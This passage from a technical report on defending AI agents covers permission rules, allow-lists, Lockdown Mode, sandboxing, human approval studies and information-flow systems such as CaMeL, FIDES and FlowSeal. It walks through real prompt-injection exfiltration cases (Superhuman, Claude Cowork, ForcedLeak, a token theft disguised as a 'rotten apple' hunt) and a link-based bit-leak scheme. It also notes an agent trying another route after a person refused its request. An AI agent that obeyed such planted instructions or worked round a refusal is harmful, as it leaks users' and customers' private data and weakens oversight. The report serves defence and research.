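If the agents exchange free text instead, an injected instruction can pass between them, though some protection may remain. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a coordinator with six specialist agents. This team completed slightly fewer tasks than single agents did, and slightly fewer attacks on it succeeded. The paper suggests that isolation between the agents caused both effects.

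### Narrowing each tool's arguments

Progent itself is a system of permission rules for tool calls. A rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and software blocks any call that no rule allows. Because different tasks need different permissions, a language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent works. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

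1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes adding the necessary tools. This expands the agent's permissions, so it requires approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
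4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so the software blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

A policy update takes effect automatically only if a logic solver confirms that the new policy allows no tool call that the old one refused. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow between approvals, even if an attacker has manipulated the model that writes the rules.

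On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark with banking, travel, chat and office tasks, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with little effect on ordinary tasks. The first policy alone reduced it to 2.5 percent, and human review of the policies reduced it to zero. But the 1.0 percent comes from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of permissions, so it depended on the policy-writing model proposing sensible rules rather than on the guarantee about shrinking permissions. Attacks on newer models also succeed less often even without Progent. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 was 6.8 percent without Progent and 0.5 percent with it.

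Progent's Slack rule fixes the recipient but accepts any message, so it would allow a summary that included a colleague's diagnosis. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only permitted calls and attacks on the agent's text output, so an image link in an answer would not be blocked either. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people easily make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that a hostile tool result may lead the update mechanism to relax them. In the version with the solver, someone must approve any relaxation, so the protection depends on how carefully they review the request. Only 6 percent of the updates on AgentDojo needed review.

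### Why lists of permitted destinations fail

An allow-list of domains stopped every leak in Lan and colleagues' test, where the attacker's server was not on the list. But in several real products, attackers got data out through an allowed domain. An allow-list also prevents the agent from researching anything on the open web.

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, loaded images only from approved domains, including docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains how instructions in an unopened email made the assistant put text from other emails into a link to the attacker's form and present the link as an image. When the browser requested the image, it submitted the text to the form, where the attacker could read it. A single answer from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the flaw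 in December 2025, and Superhuman had fixed it by the time the article was published on January 12, 2026. That April, PromptArmor reported a leak through Google Forms in OpenAI's Codex, which OpenAI has also fixed.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that blocks connections to almost every domain. In January 2026, the machine still allowed connections to Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack using a document that contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent used the key to upload a confidential file to that account without asking for approval. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to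 restrict file access. But the upload route may have stayed open for some time. VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* covered another attack through the same file service and reported that Anthropic had fixed the injection but was still working on the remaining problems.

In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the list of allowed domains included one whose registration had expired. Researchers from Noma Security bought the domain, which cost $5 according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. They hid instructions in a sales enquiry form and received customers' email addresses through an image request to the domain. Salesforce learned of the flaw in July 2025 and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce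 Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. It also regained control of the domain (The Hacker News, 2025).

These lists contained domains whose owners the vendors trusted, but the owner is often not the only one who can read what arrives. A permitted destination is safe only if no outsider can read what the agent sends there, directly or through another service. Before adding a domain, an administrator should therefore check several things:

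- Can strangers collect data there through a form, an account or a public comment? Antigravity's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests it receives.
- Does the service forward requests, as Microsoft Teams and Bing did in the attacks on Copilot?
- Whose account will the agent use? A proxy that replaced any API key with the company's own would have put the stolen Cowork file in the company's account.
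- Who owns the domain, and when does the registration expire?

A permitted website may belong to an outsider, such as a supplier, who can read any customer details the agent includes in a request to the site.

### Claude's rule on web addresses

A company can restrict whole addresses instead of just domains. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* states that Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. The agent therefore can't guess a page's address or search a site by writing the query into an address.

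Willison (2026) reported on July 15 that Anthropic had closed the gap that Ayush Paul exploited with prepared links. The documentation from before that change also allowed fetching addresses found in the results of tools that the application runs itself, such as an email retrieved by the support assistant's mail tool. If this is still allowed, a stranger could send an email with 26 links, one per letter. Each fetch would reveal log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, and ten fetches could spell out a ten-letter name if they all reached the attacker's server. A limit of one fetch per request would reduce this to a single letter.

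Anthropic warns that some risk remains and suggests limiting the number of fetches, allowing only known safe domains, or disabling the fetch tool. Its domain filter includes subdomains, so allowing a web-hosting company's domain could also allow all its customers' sites. Developers can also allow only one section of a site, which is safer when strangers can publish elsewhere on it.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

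Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that removes many of the channels ChatGPT can use to send data out, all at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on February 13 for organisations, including businesses, schools and healthcare providers. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

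OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what it changes:

- ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, which may be old or missing. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives nothing.
- ChatGPT may not show images in its ordinary answers, and it can't retrieve them from the web. Users can still upload and generate images.
- Deep research and agent mode are unavailable.
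- Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, though it can work with files the user uploads.

Memory, file uploads, conversation sharing and the use of conversations for training stay as they were.

Connected apps are harder to restrict, because many people need them for work. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and changes to outside services when they conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators choose the apps and actions, and OpenAI grades the risk:

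| Risk | App actions |
|---|---|
| High (not recommended) | Any action through an untrusted app; writing through a trusted app when an attacker might see the result |
| Medium (use with caution) | Reading through a trusted app; searching an index that the administrator manages; writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result |

No tool access is graded as low risk. Reading through a trusted app shows an attacker nothing, but it can give the agent sensitive data that leaves through another channel. The grade for writing depends on who can see the result, as it should for any permitted destination.

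Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, which has its own settings for permitted domains and types of web request. Restricting Codex to GET requests, the type a browser uses to load a page, would not be enough to prevent leaks, because these requests can also send data out, as when the Superhuman attack used one to submit its form.

OpenAI states that data can still leave in Lockdown Mode through enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques. Injected instructions in an uploaded file or a stored web page can also make an answer wrong. Willison (2026) approves of the design because an attacker's instructions can't override a limit enforced by ordinary software. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. An employee who needs live browsing for one task can easily remove the protection by turning Lockdown Mode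 off for that chat.

### Isolating code and protecting credentials

An agent that can run code can send data with a one-line program, even if it has no web or mail tool. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files and network addresses the code can reach. If the sandbox has no network access, code inside it can't contact an attacker, as when OpenDevin's container blocked the upload in Kao and colleagues' test. But the code also can't install packages, call online services or test a website. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability.

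A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that Claude Cowork's web search and web fetching bypass the network restrictions on its code, so an administrator has to limit them separately. Its scheduled tasks add another risk, because an injected instruction that succeeds once can create a task that sends out files every night.

The company can keep a password out of the agent's context by having the runtime add it to a tool call after the model has written the call. The agent then can't reveal the password, but it can still use the account, so an attacker who controls a mail agent can send mail without knowing the password. This arrangement also makes the agent less useful for repairing a faulty login or setting up a new service.

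Credentials can still enter the context through a settings file, an error message or the output of a command, and relying on the model to protect them is unwise. Willison describes an attack on the coding agent Cursor in which a support ticket contained instructions to find a "rotten apple" in the project, defined as a long string starting with "eyJ", as many access tokens do. The disguise made the model less likely to recognise the request as theft. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, which reduces the damage if someone steals them.

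### How carefully people review requests

Many agents ask a person for approval before they take a risky action. Approval guarantees only that somebody accepted the request, which may not contain the information that person needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy complete invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right because the problem lies in the earlier copying step.

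They tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
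| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best design, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers more alert than someone whose agent rarely makes an unsafe one.

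Reviewers did much worse in a test with fewer dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment where each encountered one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

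Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers also had no projects at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. That doesn't explain why they got worse as the session went on, which suggests fatigue. In Anthropic's own use, the automated check stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. PixelLeak resulted from a similar mistake. But the check is itself a model, and it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the test.

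People can also set rules in advance, but this doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. The share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among participants who wrote standing rules than among those who decided on each action separately. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in their group.

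Some people stop reviewing an agent's requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative requests. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent tried another approach. A refusal therefore needs a technical limit to enforce it, such as a block on the destination that applies to every command.

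### What the company assistant loses

The support assistant can do most of its routine work under strict limits, because most replies concern one customer and one order:

| Measure | Setting for the assistant | Work it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Less data | Tools return only the current customer's record and email thread | Compare complaints from different customers |
| Separate reading from sending | An agent without customer data reads outside web pages and returns only a delivery status and date | Use other information from those pages |
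| Narrow arguments | Replies go only to the address in the customer's record, without copies | Forward emails or reply to a new address |
| Fixed destinations | Web requests go only to couriers' tracking pages, at addresses built by software from the order | Research products and faults online |
| Plain-text answers | The chat window loads no outside images or previews | Show product photos |
| Isolated tools | The assistant can't run code, and each tool can contact only its own service | Analyse unusual attachments |
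| Hidden credentials | The runtime adds passwords after the model writes a call | Repair its own connections |
| Human approval | An employee checks free text for suppliers and changes to shared documents | Deal with suppliers overnight |

The fixed recipient protects customers from impersonators. If someone pretends to be a customer and persuades the assistant to disclose an address, the reply still goes to the real customer. A person has to handle messages from customers who have changed their email address, preferably after checking their identity another way.

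These settings don't stop the assistant from repeating an old ticket it memorised in training. They also don't stop a malicious mail package from hiding a copy of each message in an otherwise normal request to the mail service. So the company should still scan outgoing email and check its tool packages.

Checking all of the assistant's 1,000 monthly emails would take about nine hours at 33 seconds each, the time per decision in Hossain and colleagues' study. If only 50 go to suppliers, checking those would take less than half an hour, and the reviewer would be less likely to approve them out of habit. Each approval request should show the email's exact recipient and text, and which customer records the assistant used to write it.

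## Tracking where data came from and who may receive it

In information flow control, the software around the model labels data with its source when the agent reads it, passes the labels on to anything the agent makes from that data, and checks them before a tool call sends anything out. The labels show where the details in an email came from, which limits on recipients and scans of outgoing text cannot do. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s, and several groups have recently adapted it to agents.

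### Labels and the release check

A label usually has an integrity part, which records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a confidentiality part, which records who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out how labels combine. Anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of people who may read two documents, S₁ ∩ S₂ is the set who may read a summary of both.

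In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes may be read only by people allowed to read both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The software therefore won't let it reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

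These labels are coarse because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced a particular sentence in its output. Costa and colleagues therefore give all of the model's output the combined label of everything in its context.

The release check allows a tool call to send a message only if the data's label permits every recipient to read it. A separate integrity rule allows an important action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. This keeps injected instructions from triggering important actions. If they steer the agent anyway, the release check limits the damage by restricting who can receive the data.

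Sometimes a company has to release data that a label would hold back, such as a customer's address that a courier needs. This is called declassification. An attacker who could trigger it could bypass the labels, so many systems allow it only when everything that influenced the decision to release the data was trusted.

Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages allows any message from a trusted context. If the context is untrusted, it allows the message only if every member of the channel may read it or a person approves it. This protects against injection but not against mistakes. An agent that had read only trusted records could still post one customer's invoice in a channel that another customer reads. The support assistant should therefore apply this check on readers to every message.

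### One email task, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to reply to Ana, whose replacement pump hasn't arrived, and to ask the supplier about the delay. The runtime updates the label of the context after each thing the assistant reads:

| What the assistant reads | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
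| Ana's order in the database | Trusted; staff and Ana | Trusted; staff and Ana |
| Ana's email | Untrusted; staff and Ana | Untrusted; staff and Ana |
| Carl's order for the same pump | Trusted; staff and Carl | Untrusted; staff only |

The reader rule allows a reply to Ana until the assistant opens Carl's order. It then blocks any reply to her, because {staff, Ana} ∩ {staff, Carl} = {staff}. This prevents the assistant from quoting Carl's invoice to Ana by mistake, but it also blocks replies that don't mention Carl. The rule blocks the message to the supplier as soon as the assistant has read Ana's order, even if the message contains only a part number.

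The integrity rule causes a bigger problem. If sending email counts as an important action, the assistant can't send any once it has read Ana's message, so it can't do its job. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping the text of such messages away from the model that chooses the tools.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to separate a model that can use tools from one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to Ana's email, the steps would be:

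1. The planning model receives only the employee's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch Ana's order, fetch her email, summarise the complaint, draft a reply and send it to the address in the order.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables, and the planning model never reads them.
3. To summarise the complaint, the interpreter gives the email to a second model that has no tools. It stores the summary in another variable.
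4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags of the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in Ana's email can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. An attacker could still change the data in a legitimate step, such as an address that the second model extracts from an email, and the tags deal with that danger.

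The program needs steps for whatever the email might contain. If Ana writes that she has moved and now wants a refund, a program without a refund step can't give her one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that most failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In several cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

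The interpreter also has a known gap, which Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute to how it handles conditions. For example, a program might set a refund to "approved" and change it to "refused" if the customer's letter admits misuse. If the letter doesn't admit misuse, the variable stays "approved" and can keep its trusted label, even though the customer determined its value by what they wrote.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a model of all the paths it could take and tests rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and can repair the plan. Rules that depend on actual values or readers must still be checked when the program runs.

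### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. When part of a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the software stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In Ana's case, the model could see a trusted date in her email but not the text.

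The model can still put the hidden text into a message by using the variable's name. The policy can then require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body.

Some tasks depend on what the hidden text contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of reading three emails and adding a calendar entry if one contains a meeting request. The planning model can have a second model, which has no tools, answer "yes" or "no". FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer and refuse free text from the same email. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but one bit is too little to hold an instruction. The planning model can also open the variable and read the text itself, but this makes its context untrusted and restricts what it can do next.

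FIDES blocks direct copying of private data, a guarantee that Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy. It doesn't stop someone from inferring private data from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent books wheelchair-accessible vans only for customers with a disability, the van company can infer from a booking that the customer has one. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences would rule out almost any public action after the agent reads private data.

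Companies can already try FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also has an experimental version, whose rules cover only some of the tools on GitHub's MCP server.

### Security and lost work on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Progent's permission rules. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policy check reduced it to zero.

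With no attack, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across the four kinds of work. A simpler system with labels and policy checks but no hidden variables completed 42 percent, and FIDES completed 50 percent. FIDES did better than the simpler system on office, banking and chat tasks but worse on travel, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, its travel score rose from 41 to 68 percent.

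Those figures depend on labels chosen with knowledge of the attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know which fields attackers will use, so it would have to mark more of them as untrusted, and its agent would probably complete fewer tasks.

CaMeL also made agents slower and less able to complete tasks in later tests. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran it with Qwen3-max on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded, compared with 21.2 percent against the undefended agent. But it completed only 43.1 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 66.3 percent without it, and took about 13 times as long on the tasks they timed.

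Peters-Gill and colleagues used newer models too. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and measured the share of ordinary tasks completed. Multi-CaMeL, their own version, also protects the messages between agents:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
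| Claude Fable 5, on the 45 tasks without refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Newer models seem to lose less, though not always. On a second benchmark, made up of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 8 percentage points with Multi-CaMeL, while Fable 5 lost about 20. The Fable 5 figures in the table cover fewer than half the tasks. The model refused the others even without an attack, perhaps because it recognised AgentDojo as a security test.

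AgentDojo can no longer show much benefit from defences for the newest models. Without any defence, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5 percent succeeded against Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every leading model tested. Because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without rules about who may read the data, their results include the drawbacks of planning without seeing the data, but not those of blocking messages to people who shouldn't receive them.

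CaMeL does worst when a task requires the agent to follow instructions from outside sources. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with many such tasks. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with either of two models, while undefended agents completed 27 and 41. Both models were fairly small, so a stronger one might do better. But the support assistant will face this kind of task whenever a supplier's email explains how to file a claim.

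### Labels lost between agents

A team of agents can be unprotected even when CaMeL protects each agent in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which a coordinator got information about job applicants from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. They planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outsider.

The database agent and the coordinator both handled this text as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The notification agent's planning model added the email to its program.

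Multi-CaMeL divides each request into a fixed instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool, and the variables keep their tags when they move to the next agent. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without a defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and none with Multi-CaMeL. The design assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent. It doesn't cover agents that share a memory or communicate freely.

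### Tying each argument to a source

An attacker may be able to change one detail of a task instead of adding a step. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay a bill to the recipient named in a particular file, while a message from someone else names a different account. Both payments would use the same tool and amount, so a rule that checks only those would allow either one.

ToolFence accepts the recipient only from the file the user chose. A model first turns the user's request into permissions for each tool and argument, and ordinary software enforces them. If the agent needs a step the permissions don't cover, a separate model decides whether to add it, which leaves the agent more flexible than a fixed program would. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence stopped every attack, completed 64.3 percent of ordinary tasks and took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent.

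The checks on arguments provided most of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test with Llama 3.3 on another benchmark, the success rate of attacks rose from 5.1 to 24 percent. Attacks that developed over many steps remained a problem even for the full system. With Qwen3-max, 29.4 percent of these attacks succeeded against ToolFence and 35.2 percent against CaMeL.

### Disclosures that don't look like requests

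These systems mainly address injected instructions. FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues published in 2026, deals with manipulative correspondents like Emily, who wanted Mark's diagnosis from Jane's agent. The study covers three methods:

- **Collaboration.** The disclosure looks like a contribution to shared work, as on Emily's page.
- **Omission.** The attacker gives the agent a mixture of true and false statements and asks it to correct them. The statements that the agent leaves alone are confirmed, even if it writes nothing confidential.
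- **Separate channels.** The request arrives in one place and the disclosure happens in another, so a consent check that follows a single conversation doesn't connect them.

FlowSeal starts with a list of protected records, each with its owner and the people who may receive it. Software outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to approved recipients and blocks calls to banned ones. For anyone else, it gives the relevant records and the proposed text to a separate model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked". This second model can compare the text with the original records, unlike a scanner that receives only the output. It also doesn't receive the conversation in which the attacker made the request seem harmless.

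Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each with DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows the share of sensitive items leaked, compared with an agent that had detailed instructions to verify identity and obtain consent:

| Method | Consent instructions | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Omission | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks that required no sensitive information. The best prompt-based defence on these tasks completed 75.9 percent. It used simpler consent instructions than the defence in the table, which completed only 44.7 percent. The simpler instructions also had lower leak rates than those in the table, at 31.8, 54.7 and 13.3 percent for the three methods. FlowSeal still leaked much less than the simpler instructions, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks was 3.5 percentage points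 lower.

The result held in a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts. The omission method leaked 34.7 percent of the items when the agent used PrivacyChecker and none when it used FlowSeal. The test counted only facts leaked word for word, so it would have missed paraphrases.

### What FlowSeal still depends on

Shim and colleagues proved that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly classifies a message as safe, so the guarantee depends on a model's judgement. When they replaced the checker with one that approved everything, leaks through the collaboration method rose from 0.5 to 24.9 percent. With a checker that refused everything, the agent completed no ordinary tasks. The real checker's main weakness was paraphrase. It also blocked some harmless messages that mentioned a protected record without revealing its contents.

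The list of records and the list of tools both have to be complete. In one test conversation, FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered. Its published procedure also lets through any call that isn't one of the listed types. An administrator would therefore have to list tools that delete text as writing tools, or an agent could use them to confirm facts by omission without triggering a check.

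FlowSeal is also bad at sharing information when it should. In a version of the test where the owner of the records consented whenever the agent asked, only 32.7 percent of the authorised disclosures went through, compared with 61 to 86 percent for four prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often, an average of 0.71 times per run instead of about once. This probably explains only part of the gap. With the three sets of consent instructions, the share of items disclosed was about 0.65 times the number of requests per run. At that ratio, 0.71 requests would lead to about 46 percent of items being disclosed. A support department would notice the difference, because customers often ask for their own records or ask the company to send them to someone else.

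Shim and colleagues did not test FlowSeal against prompt injection, which they expect other defences to handle. FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from nine cents to about eleven and made the run 37 percent slower.

### Who enforces the rules in FIDES

By Costa and colleagues' own description of FIDES, ordinary software runs the policy check before every tool call and stops the call if the check fails. The model chooses which calls to propose and which variables to open, but it can't skip the check or change a label. This contradicts Shim and colleagues, who write that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model and is therefore open to their attacks.

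With a reader rule and correct labels, FIDES should stop the agent from writing on Emily's page. Only Jane and Mark may read the diagnosis, and Emily can read the page, so FIDES would refuse the edit whatever she called it. It would stop a leak by omission only if the policy treats deleting a line as sending information to everyone who can read the page. Nobody has tested this. Shim and colleagues left FIDES out of their comparison because they couldn't connect it to their benchmark, and Costa and colleagues tested only injected instructions.

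### Labels that become too strict

As an agent reads more, its context can only become less trusted and readable by fewer people. An assistant that handles ten customers in one session will soon have a context that only staff may read. One unnecessary step can also make the context untrusted. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, this happened when the agent listed all the Slack channels, although the user had already named the right one, and the list contained untrusted text.

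The simplest remedy for the support assistant is to start a new context for each customer. Labelling individual fields also helps, since the assistant may need only the delivery date from a long record. Costa and colleagues mention a more ambitious method that works out which messages influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer can have a less restrictive label.

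Software can also search each outgoing call for protected values instead of labelling everything the model writes. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the original values and a fixed set of encodings. This blocks fewer harmless messages than labelling the whole context would, but it misses values that the agent has paraphrased, translated or split up. PACE combines the search with other checks, and its full guarantee applies to a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version could restore some calls that one of its checks had blocked.

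### The work of labelling and writing policies

Somebody has to decide what the labels are. For an email, the software can treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. A customer database has no such list, so the company has to define who may read what, perhaps allowing each customer to read their own order but not the staff's notes about it.

Trust labels are just as hard to assign. GitHub's MCP server can now label content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. A similar rule for the company's database would be dangerous, because employees paste customers' messages into the notes field, and an instruction hidden in one of those messages would be labeled trusted. The company should label the notes field as untrusted and the order number as trusted, even though both are in the same row.

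To add an ordinary MCP server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, someone must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the tool's arguments to its results, and write or choose a policy for the tool. Tool descriptions can supply some defaults. For example, the software could always allow a tool marked as read-only and limited to internal data. But the tool's author supplies these markings, so a malicious package like the fake Postmark one could include false ones.

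CaMeL has the same weakness because it treats tool descriptions as trusted. When Li and colleagues put attacks into the descriptions, 12.3 percent succeeded against CaMeL with Qwen3-max.

### Answers that people pass on

FIDES normally runs its check before tool calls and treats an answer to the user as harmless. Alex is allowed to read Priya's sales figures, so the agent can include them in a summary for him. If he then pastes the summary into an email to Marco, the agent's software doesn't check it. The pasted text no longer has its label, and Alex may not know which parts were confidential.

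An attacker can also change the content of an answer without making the agent call a tool. An injected instruction could put a false phone number into a summary, and an employee who calls it might then read a customer's details to whoever answers. Costa and colleagues call such cases text-to-text attacks and did not count them as successful injections, because the attacks neither changed the agent's steps nor broke the confidentiality rule.

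A company could also run the check on answers. This would be useful for image links, since Microsoft suggests treating a link to any unapproved site as a public channel. The check wouldn't stop Alex from copying text he is allowed to read, but FIDES returns each answer with its label, so the chat window could show him who else is allowed to read it.

The support assistant can avoid much of this copying by creating a draft in the mail program instead of giving an employee text to paste. The software would fill in the customer's address from the order and run the reader check when the employee sends the draft. If the employee changes the recipient, the software can check the new address against the same label.

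## Testing whether a model gives up its training data

Information flow control labels the text an agent reads while it works, but not the text its model memorised in training. If the support assistant repeats part of a memorised 2021 ticket in a reply to Ana, the release check may allow the reply because the ticket was never in the context. A company therefore has to test separately what training data its model can reproduce.

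Testing matters most when the company has fine-tuned the model on private records, as it did with the support assistant. An unmodified model from a supplier could contain the company's tickets only if they had appeared on the web or the supplier had trained on the company's conversations.

### Memorisation, membership and extraction

A model has memorised a record if training left a trace specific to that record, such as a higher probability for its exact wording. Membership inference uses such traces to work out whether a given record was in the training data. Extraction makes the model output the record itself.

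Extracting a record proves that it was in the training data and that the model memorised it. But memorised training records can't always be extracted, as Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, a study of models trained on DNA. For example, fine-tuning on a customer's ticket might raise the probability that the model writes the customer's ten-digit phone number from one in ten billion to one in ten million. Someone who already has the ticket and can see the model's probabilities could detect this thousandfold change. Someone who doesn't know the number would need about ten million attempts to get it, and would then have to pick it out from millions of wrong numbers.

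The mere fact that someone's data was used for training can be sensitive. If a clinic fine-tunes a model only on its patients' messages, proving that someone's message was in the training data also proves that they are a patient. Nemecek and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which membership attacks barely beat guessing on models with very large training sets. Models fine-tuned on small, specialised sets remained vulnerable, and the support assistant is this kind of model.

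### An extraction test, step by step

Suppose the company has 50,000 tickets and wants to know whether the assistant would reveal customers' phone numbers:

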